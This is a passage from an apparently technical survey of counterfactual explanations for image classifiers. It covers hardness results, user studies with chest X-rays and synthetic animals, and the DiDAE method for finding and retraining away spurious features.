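Methods that search for the smallest change or the smallest set of pixels rarely prove that they have found it. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects results on whether any fast algorithm could be guaranteed to find it, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Such an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier or a decision tree. For networks with ReLU units the problem is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

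Finding a semifactual, the largest change that leaves a ReLU network's prediction the same, is also NP-complete. A class of problems that researchers believe to be even harder includes finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction.

The survey also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for Wachter and colleagues' objective can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best one, even for networks with one hidden layer. Here $n$ is the size of the network and $p$ is any polynomial. The proof uses networks constructed so that finding a good counterfactual would require solving a hard logic problem.

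These are worst-case results, mostly for features that are either 0 or 1. They don't show that a search on an ordinary photograph will do badly. The survey found few results for continuous features and none for counterfactuals that respect a causal model, such as those of Bjøru and colleagues.

Running the classifier on only the chosen set of pixels shows whether they are enough for the label with a given mask, and running it on all the other pixels shows whether the label changes without the chosen ones. Proving that no smaller set would be enough is harder, and Kelly and Chockler report that this problem is co-NP-complete. Calling a tool's pixels the smallest such set therefore requires a separate proof.

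## Testing whether the explanation helps people find a model's errors

The tests so far compare explanations with the classifier but don't measure what people learn from the explanations. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for testing this with people. Bender and colleagues cite research in which attribution maps were no more useful than the most similar training examples for helping people judge a model's decisions, and automatic scores barely predicted how useful the maps were.

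### Predicting the classifier's answer

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays and predicted whether the classifier had labelled them "pneumonia". The classifier had misclassified half of them. One group could move a slider to fade each X-ray into its counterfactual. For the other two groups, the slider faded in a heat map. One group's heat maps came from LIME, and the other's came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. The table gives the counterfactual group's advantage in standard deviations.

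| | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | Not significant |

The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, although it was much worse at predicting the answers.

The large effects in the first row may exaggerate how much the counterfactual group understood. Participants could see the explanation while they predicted the classifier's answer, and a counterfactual nearly always shows the opposite class. If the slider makes a cloudy lung clearer, the classifier probably predicted pneumonia. A heat map doesn't reveal the answer in this way, because it marks much the same regions for either one. The second row is better evidence because participants described the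 classifier's reasoning after the last X-ray. The counterfactual group more often mentioned the cloudiness that the classifier had learned to detect. The study did not include a group without explanations or a group that saw both kinds.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which participants see explanations for five training images and then predict the classifier's output on seven new ones, so the explanations don't give away the answers. One experiment used this design with 242 people and a classifier deliberately biased through its training photographs of huskies and wolves. A control group received uninformative explanations, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention. These explanations made people's predictions worse, so showing a bad attribution map may be more harmful than showing none. The experiments did not test counterfactuals.

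*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a combined explanation against its parts. It paired counterfactuals with "alterfactuals", which change irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the predicted class and the distance to the decision boundary the same. An alterfactual of a boot might have a different colour. This resembles the earlier example of a semifactual that changes only the lighting, but semifactuals in the usual sense move towards the boundary.

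One study randomly assigned 131 people aged 18 to 29 to see counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither, and asked them to predict whether a classifier would call a shoe an ankle boot or a sneaker. The group that saw both did better than the group that saw only counterfactuals (by 0.69 standard deviations) and the group that saw no explanations (by 0.97), but not significantly better than the group that saw only alterfactuals. Satisfaction was almost the same in the three groups that saw explanations, at 3.54 to 3.65.

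Alterfactuals may reveal the answer even more directly than counterfactuals do. The generator learns to make each one look like other images in the class the classifier chose, so a participant only has to name the shoe in the picture. This would explain why the groups did not differ when asked which features mattered to the classifier. Mertes and colleagues offer another explanation, that people already knew what distinguishes boots from sneakers.

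### Radiologists and false alarms

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) asked two radiologists to assess 240 chest X-rays for which a classifier had predicted one of six conditions. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based maps, including one from Integrated Gradients (IG), and once with a short animation in which the evidence for the condition fades. A heat map beside the animation marked the areas that changed. Each time, the radiologists rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

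A useful explanation should raise people's confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false alarms. The animation and its heat map raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01), but also raised their confidence in false alarms by 0.04 points, which was not significant, so the gap widened by only 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues say the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though some of the "false alarms" may have been correct predictions on mislabeled images. The radiologists still found the animation more intuitive and felt more confident that the classifier was using the right feature.

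*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks the results down by condition. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 in correct predictions and fell by 0.15 in false alarms. In some of these false alarms, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The animation shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious. This is how a counterfactual should help. However, each condition had only 20 false alarms, and one of six conditions could easily stand out by chance.

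One radiologist also concluded that the classifier sometimes reported a collapsed lung just because the X-ray showed a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. Such a discovery would not show up in average confidence ratings, although a developer might value it more than a slightly higher rating.

### Finding a planted bias

To test whether people can discover a bias, researchers need to know which features the classifier uses. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The position of the legs distinguished the species, but colour and block shape were also correlated with species in the training images. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the classifier relied on all three.

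The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw series of counterfactuals, and another saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score, which requires no explanation method. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
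|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 86% |
| Colour | Yes | 82% | 59% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90% | 93% |
| Background | No | 79% | 96% |
| Posture | No | 71% | 70% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, but they also led more people to believe that the background mattered. The generator had changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

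A third group saw regions highlighted for concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network. They answered 32% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. One participant noted that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. Attribution maps are ambiguous in the same way, but Sixt and colleagues did not test them.

IG with a counterfactual baseline should give little weight to a background change that the classifier ignores, so seeing its attribution map next to the counterfactual might have stopped some people from wrongly blaming the background. No known study has tested this, or compared the full set of attribution map, semifactual and counterfactual with its parts. Such a study would not have to be expensive, since Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one more type of explanation with their sorted images would cost about £1,400.

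### What preferences and trust can show

Aryal and Keane tested their informative semifactuals on 15 people. Each participant read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations, a plain semifactual or the same one with a reason added, such as a fair credit score. People chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for rejected ones.

In a second study, 15 other people chose between two plain semifactuals. They chose the one that Aryal and Keane's method rated as better, which changed the main feature more, 69% of the time for approved loans and 81% of the time for rejected ones. All the materials were text, so the results may not carry over to images. The reported significance (p < 0.0001) seems to have been calculated as if every choice were independent, although each person made 32.

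People might have preferred the longer explanation even if the reason had been false. A third version that names a feature the model ignores would test this. If people liked that version just as much, their preference would depend on being given a reason, not on whether the reason was accurate.

Ratings of trust have the same limitation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A plausible but unfaithful map could score highly on both. More trust in a prediction is an improvement only when it is warranted. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people said a model was fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

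Experts can also distrust the explanation itself, apart from the model. *MiMICRI* recombines parts of heart scans to make counterfactuals, and one medical expert objected, "that's not what a real person looks like". The developers agree that explaining a model should not automatically increase trust in it.

### Repairing the classifier

An explanation can also prove useful by helping someone fix the classifier. Bender and colleagues test this with the one-feature-at-a-time edits described earlier. Their method, DiDAE (short for Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), works on the internal representation of a vision foundation model, a large pretrained network whose features many other classifiers can reuse. A dictionary divides the representation into components, and the method looks for those that the classifier relies on:

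1. Fit a simple linear copy of the classifier that uses only a few components.
2. For each photograph, move one of these components to the highest or lowest value found in real images, whichever should push the prediction towards the other class.
3. Generate the edited image. Count it only if the real classifier changes its answer and the intended component moved in the right direction.
4. Show a person before-and-after pairs for the components with the most successful edits, and let them mark the spurious ones.
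5. Add the spurious edits to the training data with the original photographs' labels, and retrain the classifier.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use a "smiling" classifier to illustrate how the person has to decide whether a counterfactual is true or false. A true counterfactual changes the mouth, while a false one leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. The false one is the useful one for repair, because retraining on it with the label "not smiling" trains the classifier to ignore the watermark.

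In the main example, a classifier separates freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE ranked a component for railway tracks second out of 6,144, with 40 successful edits. After one round of retraining, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This average gives equal weight to four groups, freight and passenger cars with and without tracks, regardless of their size.

The test images included only 28 freight cars with tracks, and correcting one of them would raise the average by 0.9 points, which is more than the whole improvement. Many of the edits also rebuilt the entire scene, often leaving a track with no car.

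A shortcut that the researchers planted gives stronger evidence. They filtered the training photographs so that a water jet helped distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. DiDAE ranked the jet first, and retraining raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy rose more on images without a jet (from 93.4% to 98.1%) than on images with one (from 98.8% to 99.3%), as expected if the original classifier depended on the jet.

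This experiment also shows why the third step matters. One component changed the linear copy's answer on 309 images, but only four of these edits passed the checks on the real classifier and the generated image. For the water jet, 92 of 444 edits passed.

Bender and colleagues compared explanation methods by how much they helped with repair. Their main measure, Gain, is the share of the remaining error that retraining removes:

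$$\text{Gain}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is average group accuracy. In each task, the training data linked the correct feature to a misleading one: the brightness of a square to its background, blond hair to gender, and tumours to the hospital that supplied the image. The table gives Gain in per cent.

| Method | Squares | Blond hair | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
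| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

DiDAE performed best on the two tasks with real images, though its tumour result varied widely between runs and SCE had only one run on each of these tasks. DiDAE was also about 17 to 2,400 times as fast as SCE.

In this comparison, a classifier trained on unbiased data, rather than a person, decided which edits were spurious. When the researchers labelled whole components themselves, Gain stayed about the same for squares (80.1 against 79.2) but fell from 32.7 to 20.9 for blond hair, where the components were harder to tell apart. For the railway cars, the paper's first author marked the spurious components, so nobody yet knows how well an outsider would do.

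Bender and colleagues also set three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It should be a realistic image, realistic images very close to it should get the same new class, and the change should go straight across the classifier's decision boundary. The last condition conflicts somewhat with editing one feature at a time. If a classifier relies equally on hair colour and gender, the shortest way across the boundary changes both, and an edit to hair colour alone is 45° off that direction. So they also ask for several counterfactuals, each isolating one feature.

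These conditions can't be checked directly on real images, so the researchers use substitutes, including the earlier test of whether a flip carries over to a separately trained copy of the classifier. For blond hair, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over, compared with 82.7% of DiDAE's, but DiDAE repaired the classifier better. The researchers explain that SCE often painted masks and unnatural textures on faces, and that such a pattern can change the prediction of every classifier trained on the same data. They trust Gain more because it measures accuracy on real, unedited images.

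If retraining on images with a feature edited reduces the classifier's errors, that is good evidence that the classifier had used the feature, especially when accuracy improves mainly where the feature was misleading. Retraining on any additional images might also help a little, so a fair control would use the same number of edits to a component that the classifier does not use. If retraining fails to reduce the errors, the result is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have used the feature but the generated images were too poor to correct this.
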